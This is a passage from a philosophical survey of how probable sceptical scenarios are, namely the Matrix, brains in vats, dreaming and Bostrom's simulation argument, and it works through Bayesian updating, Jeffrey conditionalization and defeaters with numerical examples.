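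It may not do much better, however. Bradley thinks that because there are infinitely many levels, Level 2 should be almost as probable as Level 1, and that the simulated possibilities are together more probable than the real-world hypothesis. But whether this follows depends on how quickly the probabilities fall. Suppose that each level has a fixed fraction of the probability of the one before:

| Fraction | Level 1 | Level 2 | All levels above 1 |
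|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

Every row has infinitely many levels, and simpler worlds are always more probable. Bradley's conclusion holds in the last row but not in the first. A principle that gives neighbouring levels roughly equal probability would favour the last row, but simplicity alone doesn't require it.

The final column also overstates the danger. A world at Level 2 contains simulated people and real ones, such as the scientist who built the simulation, and you might be one of the real ones. So the probability that you are in a simulation is lower than the probability that one exists. How much lower depends on how many simulated people there are.

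According to the numerousness argument, each version of a complicated theory is less probable because more versions share the theory's probability. If the world is as likely to be simple as complicated, and the simple theory has three versions while the complicated one has five, then each simple version has a probability of 1/6 and each complicated version 1/10. Simulation theories have more versions because they involve more than one universe. In a single universe, Newton's laws either hold or they don't. If there is also a simulated universe, they might hold in both, in neither, or in either one alone, which makes four possibilities. Versions can also differ in whether anyone is deceiving the simulated people on purpose, and in what their apparent universe is really made of.

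Each version of the simulation hypothesis therefore gets a small share of the probability. But Bradley acknowledges that the total probability for each level stays the same, and your confidence that there is a table depends on that total. If you are in a matrix that contains no tables, there is no table whether or not Newton's laws hold in the universe outside it.

### What separates Huemer and Bradley

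Huemer finds strong support for the real world and Bradley finds only weak support, largely because they count different things. An example that Bradley takes from Hans Reichenbach shows the difference. Some people live inside a huge cube with walls of white cloth. Birds outside cast shadows on the ceiling, and mirrors cast a second set on one of the walls. If the people see that a shadow on the ceiling and a shadow on the wall always move together, they might wonder whether one bird is causing both or each shadow has its own cause.

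Bradley says that people who see two bird shadows making matching movements should prefer the hypothesis of one bird because one thing is simpler than two. He says this doesn't depend on the matching movements being especially improbable, since any exact pair of paths is improbable. But suppose a bird could follow any of a hundred paths, all equally probable. If one bird casts both shadows, the probability of this exact pair of paths is 1/100. If two birds fly independently, it is 1/10,000. The movements therefore multiply the odds in favour of one bird by a hundred, which matters far more than a slight preference for one thing over two.

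Bradley could make both likelihoods 1 by writing the exact paths into each hypothesis, as he does with your experiences. The factor of a hundred would then reappear in the priors, because two birds that happen to follow matching paths are a much more special case than one bird that follows a single path. Likewise, if you define the vat hypothesis so that it entails all of your experiences, its prior has to reflect how improbable it is that scientists would choose them. Bradley's levels don't include this. He stipulates that the simulation at Level 2 is realistic without lowering the prior to account for it, whereas Huemer would say that a realistic simulation is only one of many that the scientist might have built.

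Bradley doesn't deny any of this. He sets aside Huemer's argument about likelihoods, and says that his own results and arguments from evidence might together be enough to justify belief in the real world. But his article does show that simplicity alone contributes little. If the real-world hypothesis has a large advantage, most of it must come from the fact that a simulator could have done many other things.

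### Whether the probabilities can bear the weight

Both philosophers rely on some form of the principle of indifference, which has the well-known problem that it gives different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose you know only that someone travelled 100 miles in between one and two hours. If every duration is equally probable, the probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But it follows from what you know that the average speed was between 50 and 100 miles an hour. If every speed is equally probable, the probability is 2/3, because a trip of less than an hour and a half requires a speed above 66.7 miles an hour.

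Huemer thinks that 2/3 is correct because the speed of a journey explains how long it takes, and not the other way round. He also points out that the principle can be right in some cases even if it fails in others. Both points are reasonable, but the duration sometimes explains the speed, as when a driver chooses her speed so that she arrives at a certain time.

The problem is worse for the scientists' purposes. Huemer mentions eight, one of which is a realistic simulation of ordinary life in the past. If all eight are equally probable, that one has a probability of 1/8. But if you replace another of the eight, making a brain see purple, with a thousand purposes, one for each of a thousand colours, the probability of a realistic simulation falls to 1 in 1,007. With equal priors, and leaving aside equipment and skill, your credence that you are a brain in a vat should be 1/9 on the first list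 and about one in a thousand on the second. Huemer says that a sceptic who wants a different answer must find a better way to divide the possibilities. That is fair if the question is whether the vat hypothesis is less probable than the real-world hypothesis, since it is less probable on both lists. But the choice of list makes a great deal of difference to how confident you should be that there is a table.

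Philosophers also disagree about what kind of probability this is. Huemer means logical probability, which measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, regardless of what anyone believes. Critics doubt that we can know such probabilities without experience. They say, for example, that people who had never seen a coin would have no idea how likely it was to land heads, and that we know only because we have watched many coins land.

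Huemer replies that nobody can see a probability. Watching coin tosses helps only if you have reason to think that they support a claim about the chance of heads, and this is already a judgement about probability. If every such judgement rested on an earlier one, the series would never end, so we must be able to make some of them without observation. This is a good argument that we have some knowledge of probability that doesn't depend on observation. But it is much easier to judge that a thousand tosses are a guide to the next one than to judge what possible scientists would do with a brain in a vat.

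A sceptic might reject all judgements of probability. Huemer answers that such a sceptic can't then say that our beliefs about the external world are poorly supported, because that is also a judgement of probability. He is right, but rejecting all such judgements leaves everyone, including the sceptic, with no credence at all.

### Trust without evidence

Crispin Wright thinks it can be rational to reject the Matrix hypothesis without calculating anything or having evidence against it. A warrant is, roughly, whatever makes it rational to accept something. In his part of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies 2004), Wright calls a proposition a cornerstone for a region of thought if you could not rationally claim warrant for any belief in that region without warrant for the proposition. The claim that you are not in the Matrix is a cornerstone for your beliefs about tables, chairs and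 everything else around you.

Sceptics argue that you can never get evidence for this cornerstone. If you measure your desk and find that it is 1.75 metres long, your evidence is only as good as your reason to think that you used an accurate tape measure properly. In the same way, a test for whether you are dreaming is only as good as your reason to think that you really carried it out and didn't dream that you had. Wright points out that even if this is correct, you might still have a warrant that requires no evidence, which he calls an entitlement. *On Epistemic Entitlement II* (Wright 2014) describes the attitude that an entitlement permits as trust.

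Ordinary enquiry gives some reason to think that such warrants exist. In *Perceptual Justification*, Wright (2024) describes a careful experimenter who checks her readings and calculations, but not whether her morning coffee contained a drug that makes people misread instruments while feeling lucid. Checking that would require further assumptions, and she could never check them all. Wright therefore considers an enquiry without unchecked assumptions impossible.

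The argument shows that we have to take some things for granted, but not how confident we should be of them. The experimenter can also explain why the risk from her coffee is tiny, since she knows how rarely anyone drugs coffee, but she has no similar evidence about how rarely anyone is in a Matrix.

Wright himself raised the worry that the lack of evidence for cornerstones would spread upwards "like rising damp" to the beliefs that depend on them. In *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, Moretti and Wright (2022) explain this worry by saying that you run a significant epistemic risk in accepting something if you neither know it nor have more evidence for it than against it. If you have no evidence that there is a material world, you run such a risk in accepting that there is one. There can't be a table unless there is a material world, so you seem to run the same risk in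 accepting that there is a table, and it is unclear how you could know that there is one.

Wright's original answer was that you may know it anyway. If there is a material world and your senses are working properly, looking at the table can give you knowledge of it. You lack evidence that you have this knowledge, but you are entitled to suppose that you do. *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* argues that the objection still has force.

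Moretti and Wright also consider ways to measure risk without probability. On Duncan Pritchard's view, the risk you run in accepting something depends on how different the world would have to be for it to be false. If you live in a material world, a world with no matter would be extremely different, so you run little risk in accepting that there is matter. On another view, the risk depends on how normal it would be for the claim to be false. Winning a lottery is a normal event, however improbable, because someone has to win. If the prize were execution, each ticket holder's risk would be large on this view, no matter how many tickets there were.

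These measures may capture part of what people mean by risk, but they can't replace a credence. You can give the Matrix hypothesis a credence of 0.3 and still be certain that a matrix would be extremely different from the real world. Your credence that there is a table would then be at most 0.7, even if you were living in the real world and ran very little risk in Pritchard's sense.

Entitlement could still support a high credence. In his criticism of dogmatism, Wright discusses Stephen Schiffer's version of the Bayesian objection, which requires a low starting probability that we are being fooled. He suggests that this low probability would fit well with an entitlement to reject that possibility. I agree, but a starting probability of one in a hundred would fit as well as one in a million, and his account gives no way to choose between them.

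### Perception without explanation

In *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, Reynolds rejects the comparison of explanations altogether, because he thinks that we don't infer the existence of tables from the way things look. Suppose you see and hear Sarah giving a talk at a conference. You believe the speaker is Sarah because you know how to recognise her. But you infer that she submitted her paper in the usual way, because that best explains why she is there. If someone says that the organisers might have sent her a special invitation, they are offering a rival explanation, which you need some reason to reject. To challenge your belief that the speaker is Sarah, they would more naturally ask whether you know her well enough to recognise her or had a good view.

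According to Reynolds, sceptics mislead us by offering a rival explanation for a belief that never depended on an explanation. We are used to answering such challenges, so we feel that we must answer this one. This would explain two odd features of scepticism. A vague story about a demon or alien scientists can trouble people almost as much as a detailed one, although details should matter if people were comparing explanations. The doubts also fade soon after people stop thinking about them, whereas people who learn that solid objects are mostly empty space easily go on believing it.

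Reynolds concludes that he needs no independent reason to give sceptical scenarios a low probability. He knows by perception that he is typing, and infers that no demon is merely making him think so. This plausibly describes how people come to believe that there is a table in front of them, since hardly anyone compares hypotheses first, but it is less helpful for working out how confident they should be. Reynolds agrees that if you hear that Sarah has an identical twin who is also a philosopher, you should doubt that you are seeing Sarah. How much you should doubt it depends on how probable it is that the twin is speaking, and you can't work that out from your skill at recognising Sarah. In the same way, your credence in the Matrix hypothesis limits how confident you should be that there is a table, however you came to believe it.

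Huemer, who also defends a direct theory of perception, suggests in his exchange with Caplan how such a theory might yield a credence. You could give a high prior to the claim that things are generally as they appear, and he thinks that rationality may require this. Doing so differs from giving the real-world hypothesis a high prior, because you would have no reason to believe in a real world until you had some experiences. A high prior on appearances being accurate makes it improbable that there is no table when there appears to be one, which is what White's calculation requires. But a requirement to trust appearances doesn't settle how high the prior should be, so it can't resolve a disagreement between someone who adopts 0.99 and someone who adopts 0.999999.

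## How background beliefs change the weight of a scenario

Someone who starts out 99.9999 per cent confident that things are as they appear shouldn't stay that confident after taking a hallucinogen. Schwarz, in *Evidentialism, conservatism, skepticism*, imagines a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of causing very realistic hallucinations of rain. You know this and have taken the drug, and it now seems to be raining. Schwarz thinks you should be little more than 50 per cent confident that your experience is reliable.

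You should often be less confident than that. Suppose that the drug always makes you seem to see rain if it works, that otherwise you seem to see rain only when it is raining, and that it rains one day in five. The probability that the drug works is 0.5. The probability that it fails and you see real rain is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. So once you seem to see rain, your credence that the drug has worked should rise from 0.5 to 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. It might be raining anyway, so your credence in rain should be 0.33. In a place where it rains nine days in ten, the same calculation gives a much higher figure:

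| What you believe beforehand | Credence in rain before you look | Credence in rain after you seem to see it |
|---|---|---|
| No drug, rain one day in five | 0.2 | 1 |
| Drug, rain one day in five | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Drug, rain nine days in ten | 0.9 | 0.95 |

You have the same experience in every row, so only what you know about the drug and the climate changes how confident you should be in what you see. The first row ignores ordinary mistakes.

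### When you know the chances

Schwarz's other case is about a brain in a vat. Suppose you know that someone has tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, nothing special will happen to you. If it landed tails, you will slowly turn into a brain in a vat over the next ten years without noticing. Your credence that you will become a brain in a vat should be 0.5. This will be a sceptical scenario in ten years, but it isn't one yet, because for now your eyes work and your friends are real.

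When the ten years are up, you still remember the coin, but nothing you have experienced in that time indicates how it landed. Your credence that you are a brain in a vat should therefore still be 0.5. If there is no table beside the vat, your credence that there is a table in front of you can be at most 0.5. An ordinary person looking at the same table might reasonably be 99.9 per cent confident that it is there.

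The usual presumption that sceptical scenarios deserve little credence seems to have no effect here. Schwarz attributes this to the Principal Principle, under which, roughly, your credence in something should equal its objective chance if you know that chance and have no better information. He finds it strange that this principle should override the presumption.

It is less strange if the presumption is about priors. Before you heard about the coin, the scenario required both that someone had set up this arrangement and that the coin had landed tails. Nearly all of the improbability lay in the arrangement. Arguments that sceptical scenarios are complicated, or that few scientists would bother to simulate an ordinary life, are reasons to doubt that anyone has set one up. Once you know that someone has, you are uncertain only about how the coin landed.

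### Whether to keep an old credence

Schwarz was looking for a case that would separate two policies. Evidentialism tells you to proportion your credences to the evidence you have now. The other policy tells you to keep your old credence in a hypothesis until you learn something that, by your own earlier standards, bears on it. (Schwarz calls this second policy conservatism, but it is not the conservatism about perception that opposes dogmatism.)

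The policies could disagree. Suppose your evidence today makes it rational to have a credence of 0.1 that you will become a brain in a vat within ten years. Ten years later, the hypothesis is about whether your senses are working now, and a presumption in favour of your senses might allow it a credence of only 0.01. Under evidentialism you should then adopt 0.01, whereas under the other policy you should stay at 0.1, because you have learned nothing relevant. For instance, you were just as likely to wake up one morning and seem to see rain whether or not you had become a brain in a vat.

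The coin doesn't separate the policies, because your evidence after ten years includes your memory of the coin, so evidentialism also seems to recommend 0.5. Schwarz therefore replaces the coin with a rumour that you will end up in a vat. The rumour isn't very credible, but it raises your credence from about 10⁻²⁵ to about 0.1. If the presumption in favour of your senses outweighs a mere rumour, evidentialism recommends a credence much lower than 0.1 after the ten years. Schwarz admits that this argument isn't very convincing. You still remember the rumour, and he asks whether you may dismiss it just because its truth would be bad news about your present situation.

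Suppose a rumour leads you to give a credence of 0.1 to being in a vat in ten years' time. I don't think you may give the rumour much less credence when that time comes, unless something has happened in between that was more probable if the rumour was false. You could foresee the drop, yet you should now expect 0.1 to be a more accurate credence then than 0.01. An evidentialist can agree, because the memory of a rumour is also evidence.

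### Neo's escape

Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, has much better evidence than a rumour. He takes a red pill from the rebel leader Morpheus, finds himself in a pod, and joins the rebels on their hovercraft. He concludes that machines had been simulating his old life and that he has now escaped. In Elga (2003), *Why Neo was too confident that he had escaped the Matrix*, this is only one of four types of explanation:

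1. Neo's old life as a computer nerd was a simulation, and he has escaped from it to live on the hovercraft.
2. His old life was real, and the red pill put him into a simulation of life as a rebel.
3. His old life was real, and the pill took him to a very different place, where the rebels wrongly think that they have escaped from a simulation. He travels back and forth between the two places, and has special powers in one of them.
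4. He is in a simulation for the whole film. It may be a simulation within a simulation, from which he has climbed up one level, or a single simulation that lets him experience life as an action hero.

Elga agrees that Neo should believe something of this general sort has happened to him. But he thinks Neo is far too confident of the first explanation, because the second and fourth account for his experiences just as well.

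When Neo discovers that his earlier life was simulated, he loses one of the best reasons for trusting his senses. People who have never had such an experience can say that a simulation of a whole life is very improbable. Neo can't use this to dismiss the idea that the hovercraft is simulated, because his own explanation of his past already includes a simulation of that kind. Nor can he dismiss it on the grounds that the hovercraft seems real, since his simulated flat seemed real too.

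Elga mentions three theories of why it is ordinarily reasonable to reject sceptical hypotheses, and leaves open how they would apply to Neo. None seems to favour explanation 1, a real escape. The first theory is that sceptical hypotheses are inherently less plausible than the hypothesis that our senses are reliable. But explanations 1 and 2 both make one part of Neo's life real and the other simulated, so it is hard to see why explanation 1 should be more plausible. The second theory is that you need no justification to go on disbelieving sceptical hypotheses as long as your beliefs fit together. That would favour explanation 2 or 3, which let Neo keep nearly all his old beliefs. The third theory, held by dogmatists, is that experience itself justifies belief. If Neo takes both his old and new experiences at face value, he should prefer explanation 3, because it is the only one in which the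 flat and the hovercraft are both real.

Neo then discovers that he is The One, a saviour with special powers whom the rebels have been waiting for. Elga counts this as evidence against a real escape. It is very unlikely that Neo of all people would be The One if he had really escaped, but this would be much less surprising in a simulation designed around him.

Suppose that Neo ignores explanation 3 and starts with odds of 3 to 2 in favour of a real escape over a further simulation, and that the probability of his being The One is 1 in 1,000 if he has escaped and 1 in 10 if he is in a further simulation. Multiplying each side of the odds by the corresponding probability gives 0.003 to 0.2, or 3 to 200. His credence in a real escape falls from 0.6 to about 0.015. If simulations contain no real tables, his credence that there is a table on the hovercraft can be no higher than that, however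 solid it feels. Huemer argued that the dullness of our lives is evidence against our being in vats, but Neo no longer has that evidence because his life is no longer dull.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is open to question. In the film, Morpheus has been searching for The One and contacts Neo because he thinks he has found him. If Neo knows this, he should think a person Morpheus rescued is more likely to be The One. If this raises the likelihood from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the odds become 0.15 to 0.2, or 3 to 4, and his credence in a real escape rises from about 1.5 per cent to 43 per cent.

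### Confirmational holism

Confirmational holism is the view that what an experience supports depends on your other beliefs. David Christensen gives the example of two people who have the same expectations about the colour of a tablecloth in the next room, then go in and have the same experience. But one of them believes she is taking part in a psychology experiment with misleading lighting, so she should draw a different conclusion about the colour.

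Ordinary conditionalization easily handles cases like this if what you learn is how things look. The same appearance can support different conclusions because people's earlier credences differ, as with the drug and the rain. Christensen and Jonathan Weisberg found a difficulty for Jeffrey's rule, which generalizes conditionalization to experiences that change your credence in something without making you certain of it. If the experience changes only your credence about the colour, the rule may not allow later news about the lighting to undo that change.

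Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, illustrates the difficulty with a woman called Sabeen, who sees a cube that looks red. Before she looks, she thinks it is equally likely to be red or green. She is also 90 per cent confident that the lighting is normal. The other possibility is a trick light that can make things look any colour, and she has no more reason to expect it to make the cube look red than green. Suppose that seeing the cube raises her credence that it is red to 0.95. The difficulty then arises in four steps:

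1. Before Sabeen looks, the lighting and the colour have nothing to do with each other. Her credence in the trick light is 0.1 whether she supposes that the cube is red or that it is green.
2. Jeffrey's rule changes her credences in red and green, but it doesn't change her credence in anything else given that the cube is red, or given that it is green. This property is called rigidity. Her credence in the trick light is therefore still 0.1 on either supposition.
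3. If the trick light is equally probable whether the cube is red or green, then red must be equally probable whether the light is normal or not. So given the trick light, her credence in red is also 0.95.
4. When she looks up and discovers the trick light, she conditionalizes on this, and her credence in red stays at 0.95.

This is clearly wrong. She has discovered that the cube's appearance is worthless as evidence of its colour, so she should go back to 0.5. The third column below shows what the rule does when she applies it to colour alone, and the last column shows the credences she ought to have:

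| Possibility | Before she looks | Jeffrey's rule, colour alone | Correct credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, normal light | 0.45 | 0.855 | 0.90 |
| Red cube, trick light | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Green cube, normal light | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Green cube, trick light | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Credence in red, given the trick light | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The last two columns both give her a total credence of 0.95 that the cube is red. They differ only in what she should think if she finds out about the light.

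The difficulty matters for the dogmatist who answers White by letting experience directly raise her credence that there is a table. Suppose she raises it to 0.9999, applying Jeffrey's rule to the table alone. She then learns that a computer is feeding her experiences while her body lies in a room that is as likely as not to contain a table. Before she looked, this scenario was irrelevant to whether there was a table, so under the rule her credence stays at 0.9999 even after she learns that the scenario is true. The Matrix hypothesis does not cause this problem if it rules out there being a table, because learning that it is true would lower her credence in the table to 0.

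### Repairing the rule

Several philosophers, including Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, and Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, reply that Sabeen has applied the rule to the wrong set of possibilities. Jeffrey's rule works only if the experience leaves certain conditional credences unchanged, and here it doesn't. In the correct column, Sabeen's credence in the trick light given that the cube is red is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, down from 0.1 before she looked. She should therefore apply the rule to all four combinations of colour and lighting.

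Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, defends this repair with an example about his daughter's new bicycle. It looks green to him, but a colleague has claimed to have put a colour-distorting drug in his coffee. Miller thinks the experience should directly set his credence in each combination of the bicycle's colour and whether he was drugged. This also allows for partial defeaters. If the drug would make his colour vision only somewhat less reliable, he can give more credence to the possibility that the bicycle is green and he was drugged. Learning that he was drugged will then reduce his confidence that the bicycle is green by less.

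Weisberg concedes that this produces the right results, but objects that the rule was supposed to determine how new evidence and old beliefs combine. Now we have to work that out before we know which credences to put into the rule. Miller replies, as in his defence of dogmatism, that no form of conditionalization can turn an experience directly into new credences. The reply is fair, but Christensen's complaint about leaving such effects outside the model applies here too.

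The repair also makes Jeffrey's rule less attractive. According to *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, the possibilities have to cover the lighting, whether your eyes are working, whether you are dreaming, and so on. One of the main arguments for the rule was that it is hard to state exactly what you learn from an experience in a sentence. It is not much easier to list every way the experience might mislead you and give each one a new credence.

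Gallow offers a method for filling in the correct column. He suggests that Sabeen's experience gives her evidence with a condition attached. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if the trick light is on, she has no evidence about its colour at all. She should work out her credence in red separately for each kind of lighting, then average the two results, weighted by her credences about the lighting:

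0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

When she learns that the trick light is on, only the second part is left, and her credence goes back to 0.5.

If Sabeen took the seemingly simpler approach of conditionalizing on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red", she would exclude only the green cube in normal light, and her credence in normal lighting would fall from 9/10 to 9/11. A green-looking cube would have had the same effect. So she would know before looking that she was about to become more suspicious of the lighting, whatever she saw. Gallow points out that you could exploit this by selling her a bet for $99 that pays $110 if the lighting is normal, then buying it back for $90 after she has looked.

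The simple version of Gallow's rule never changes Sabeen's credence about the lighting. That is right in her case, but it would be wrong if the trick light were twice as likely to make the cube look red as to make it look some other colour, because a red appearance would then be some evidence for the trick light. Gallow therefore extends the rule so that experience can also confirm or disconfirm beliefs about the lighting. In *The Art of Learning*, Konek proposes another rule that respects holism, and defends the rule on grounds of accuracy.

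Huber (2014) argues in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm* that no new rule is needed. In Huber's example, Sophia looks at a sock and becomes more confident that it is red. If this is the only direct effect of her experience, she has learned nothing about why her confidence rose. For all she believes, testimony or clairvoyance could have raised it. So she has no reason to change her mind about the sock when she hears that the lighting makes all socks look red. We expect her to change it only because we know she was using her eyes.

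I think Huber is right about this, which suggests that we can avoid the problem simply by including the appearance in what Sophia learns. McBride's red table example already does this. You learn that the table looks red, and if you then learn that the light is red, ordinary conditionalization returns your confidence to 0.5.

Gallow and Miller both reply that this only moves the problem to beliefs about appearances, which might also be open to doubt. A neuroscientist might have given Sabeen a drug that makes her an unreliable judge of how things look to her. If she retreats to how things appear to appear, the holist can imagine a drug that makes her unreliable about that too. But the Matrix hypothesis offers another explanation of why you seem to see a table, without casting doubt on whether you do, so you can safely conditionalize on the appearance when assessing that hypothesis.

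### Defeaters of defeaters

A defeater can have its own defeater. Suppose a colleague tells Sabeen that the trick light is on, which raises her credence that it is on from 0.1 to 0.9. On Gallow's simple rule, her credence that the cube is red falls from 0.95 to 0.55. She then learns that the colleague was talking about the room next door. Her credence that the trick light is on returns to 0.1, and her credence that the cube is red to 0.95, although she hasn't looked at the cube again.

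Reasons for dismissing a scenario can lose their force in the same way. Gallow says that if you believe something only because a background theory vouches for it, evidence against the theory should make you doubt the belief too. Suppose your main reason for thinking the Matrix hypothesis improbable is that you believe nobody could ever build a simulation good enough to live in. If this background belief is true, you are not in a matrix. Suppose you also think that if it is false, the probability that you are in a matrix is 0.2. Your credence in the Matrix hypothesis then depends on how sure you are that nobody could build one:

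| Credence that nobody could build one | Credence in the Matrix hypothesis | Ceiling on credence in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.00002 | 0.99998 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If a lecture by an engineer lowers your credence in this background belief from 0.99 to 0.5, the Matrix hypothesis becomes fifty times as probable. The lecture needn't have mentioned you or your furniture. If you later discover that the engineer made up the results, the hypothesis becomes improbable again. (Your evidence about computers has an odd feature, since if you are in a matrix, every computer you have ever seen was a simulated one.)

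A scenario can remain improbable even after you lose a reason to dismiss it. The last row depends on the figure of 0.2. If you thought that people who could build a matrix would hardly ever use it to simulate ordinary lives, you might replace 0.2 with 0.0002. Your credence in the Matrix hypothesis would then be only 0.0001, even if you had no idea whether anyone could build a matrix. But this low figure also depends on a background belief, which someone could give you reason to doubt. Caplan did something like this when he asked Huemer why scientists with a brain in a vat wouldn't simulate real life.

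Doubts about your own reasoning, like those of Schoenfield's tired detective, are harder to deal with than doubts about engineers. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explains why conditionalization doesn't easily resolve them, using the example of a pilot who works out from her gauges that she has enough fuel and then hears from ground control that hypoxia has impaired her reasoning.

If ground control had told the pilot that her gauges were broken, conditionalization would explain why she should become less confident. But before she took off, she didn't think that the state of her brain during the flight had any bearing on what the gauges would show about the fuel. If she follows her earlier credences, she will therefore ignore the hypoxia and remain confident. As with Sabeen's light, something that seemed irrelevant beforehand ought to matter afterwards. But the pilot's reasoning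 is in doubt, so she can't solve the problem just by taking account of how things look.

Suppose you dismiss the Matrix hypothesis because of a long argument about what simulators would want, then learn that you were as tired as the detective when you worked through it. If she should return to the credence she had before her night's reasoning, you should presumably return to the one you had before considering the argument. The detective knows that hers was 0.5, but most people had no definite credence in the Matrix hypothesis before they started to think about it. They would know that they had lost their reason for dismissing it, but not how seriously to take it now.

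## Estimates from dreams, computer simulations and cosmology

Philosophers who write about scepticism rarely say how probable they think a sceptical scenario is. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *1% Skepticism*, suggests a credence of 0.1 to 1 per cent that some radically sceptical scenario is true. He would accept a figure ten times higher or lower, but he thinks a doubt of this size is large enough to affect some choices. Some philosophers have told him that this credence is far too high.

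The estimate combines doubts arising from dreams, simulations and cosmology with an allowance for scenarios he has overlooked. He bases the first three doubts on beliefs many educated people hold about sleep, computers and the universe, so someone with different beliefs should reach different figures.

### Grounded doubt

In the blog post *Grounds for a Sliver of Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2018) compares the possibility that alien neuroscientists put your brain in a vat last night with the possibility that you are dreaming. Both are possible, but only the second has any support from what we already believe. People dream often, and some experts think dreams can feel exactly like waking life.

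Schwitzgebel thinks those experts are probably wrong. But a theory can give you grounds for doubt even if it is probably wrong, because your credence in a scenario must be at least as high as this product:

P(theory) × P(scenario | theory)

If you give a theory a credence of 10 per cent, and the theory would make a scenario 1 per cent probable, your credence in the scenario must be at least 0.1 per cent. Schwitzgebel knows of no theory that supports the alien scenario in this way, so he gives it a credence of less than 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million. He also finds it hard to give much credence to being a madman in a ditch who hallucinates that he is a philosopher.

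Martin Cooke, commenting on the post, suggested that the aliens deserve a probability of at least 1 per cent because of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. Perhaps they are powerful enough to hide from us. Schwitzgebel replied that even the wilder solutions to the paradox, such as the idea that aliens keep us in a kind of zoo, don't make it likely that they have put your brain in a vat. Even if the probability that such aliens exist is respectable, it must be multiplied by the tiny probability that they have done this to you.

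Another commenter, Randolph Mayes, connected the distinction with the view that you may keep your present credences until you meet evidence against them. Schwitzgebel agreed that something like this is partly behind his interest in grounded doubts. If you already trust most of your beliefs, the grounds for a sceptical scenario can suggest how probable it is, which its bare possibility can't. But someone who demands that you first justify all your beliefs from scratch won't care that one scenario fits them better than another.

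### Dreams

In *Credence-First Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2022) complains that epistemologists usually invent a far-fetched scenario and then argue about the nature of knowledge. He thinks that anyone who wants to know how likely it is that they are dreaming should look at what dreams are like.

Sitting in his office, he has several reasons to think he is awake. He can see his desk, hear the motorway and feel the keyboard all at once and in detail, whereas dreaming, on the theory he prefers, is more like imagining than seeing. His surroundings also fit his memories of the day. The words on the page stay still, a pinch hurts and the light switch works.

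However, Schwitzgebel seems to remember dreams in which he thought he had woken up in an ordinary room. Researchers including Antti Revonsuo, Allan Hobson and Jennifer Windt also think that dreams can be highly realistic. Schwitzgebel therefore gives a 20 per cent credence to being wrong about what dreams are generally like. If he is wrong, he gives a 20 per cent credence to often having dreams as mundane as an afternoon in his office. Multiplying the two gives a 4 per cent credence that such experiences are common in his dreams.

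His credence that he is dreaming now is about 0.1 per cent, give or take a factor of ten. He doesn't calculate this last step, but if such dreams are common, and one in forty of his office-like experiences is a dream, his credence that he is dreaming should be 0.04 × 0.025, or 0.1 per cent. He sees no good way to get it down to 0.001 per cent. That would require only one in 4,000 of these experiences to be a dream, which would hardly count as common.

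The figure of 4 per cent is uncertain. Schwitzgebel says he isn't sure he would risk $1,000 to win $250 by betting that he doesn't often have such dreams. If his credence that he does were 4 per cent, the bet's expected gain would be $200. His hesitation suggests either that he dislikes gambling or that his real credence is closer to 20 per cent, at which the bet would be fair.

The tests for being awake may also be weaker than they seem. Toby, a commenter on the 2018 post, remembers often feeling sure that he was awake during bizarre dreams. A test is useful only if you would notice failing it. If a page always looks stable when you are awake, but also looks stable in half your dreams, then seeing a stable page only halves the odds that you are dreaming.

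### Bostrom's simulation argument

Nick Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument starts from beliefs about computers and gives a much higher estimate. Summers and Arvan (2021) set out its steps in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*. Bostrom assumes that a mind doesn't have to be made of living cells, so a computer that simulated a brain in enough detail would be conscious. He then considers "posthuman" civilisations, which have most of the technology that the laws of physics allow. Such a civilisation could use only a tiny fraction of its computing power to run enormous numbers of ancestor simulations, which simulate people who lived in the past.

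Let *p* be the fraction of human civilisations that become posthuman, *w* the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and *n* the average number of simulations they run. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who are in simulations is then:

pwn / (pwn + 1)

The 1 stands for the original, unsimulated history. Suppose that one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, that one in ten of those is interested, and that each of these runs 1,000 simulations. Then *pwn* is 10, so there are ten simulated people for every real one, and the fraction is 0.91. Bostrom thinks that *n* would be far larger than 1,000. The fraction must then be close to 1 unless *p* or *w* is close to 0, which leaves three alternatives:

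1. Almost no civilisations like ours become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations want to run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

To reach a conclusion about you, Bostrom also applies a principle of indifference to people. If the third alternative is true and you have no further evidence about whether you are in a simulation, your credence that you are should match the fraction of people who are. According to Schwitzgebel, Bostrom gives the three alternatives roughly equal weight, so his credence that we are in a simulation is about one in three. Godfrey-Smith (2023) reports that Chalmers's figure is about 25 per cent.

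Summers and Arvan dispute the assumption that a digital simulation could have experiences like ours. They argue that brains increasingly appear to be analogue devices, in which continuously varying physical quantities matter, and that consciousness may depend on those quantities themselves. If so, we could live in a simulation only as real brains connected to one, as in *The Matrix*. They doubt that many people in an advanced society would choose simulated lives like ours when they could be wizards or rock stars instead. If all this is right, the probability that we are in a simulation is "immeasurably small".

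But Summers and Arvan also think nobody is well placed to know how likely their view of consciousness is. If you are 90 per cent sure they are right, and would otherwise give the simulation hypothesis a credence of one in three, your credence should still be about one in thirty.

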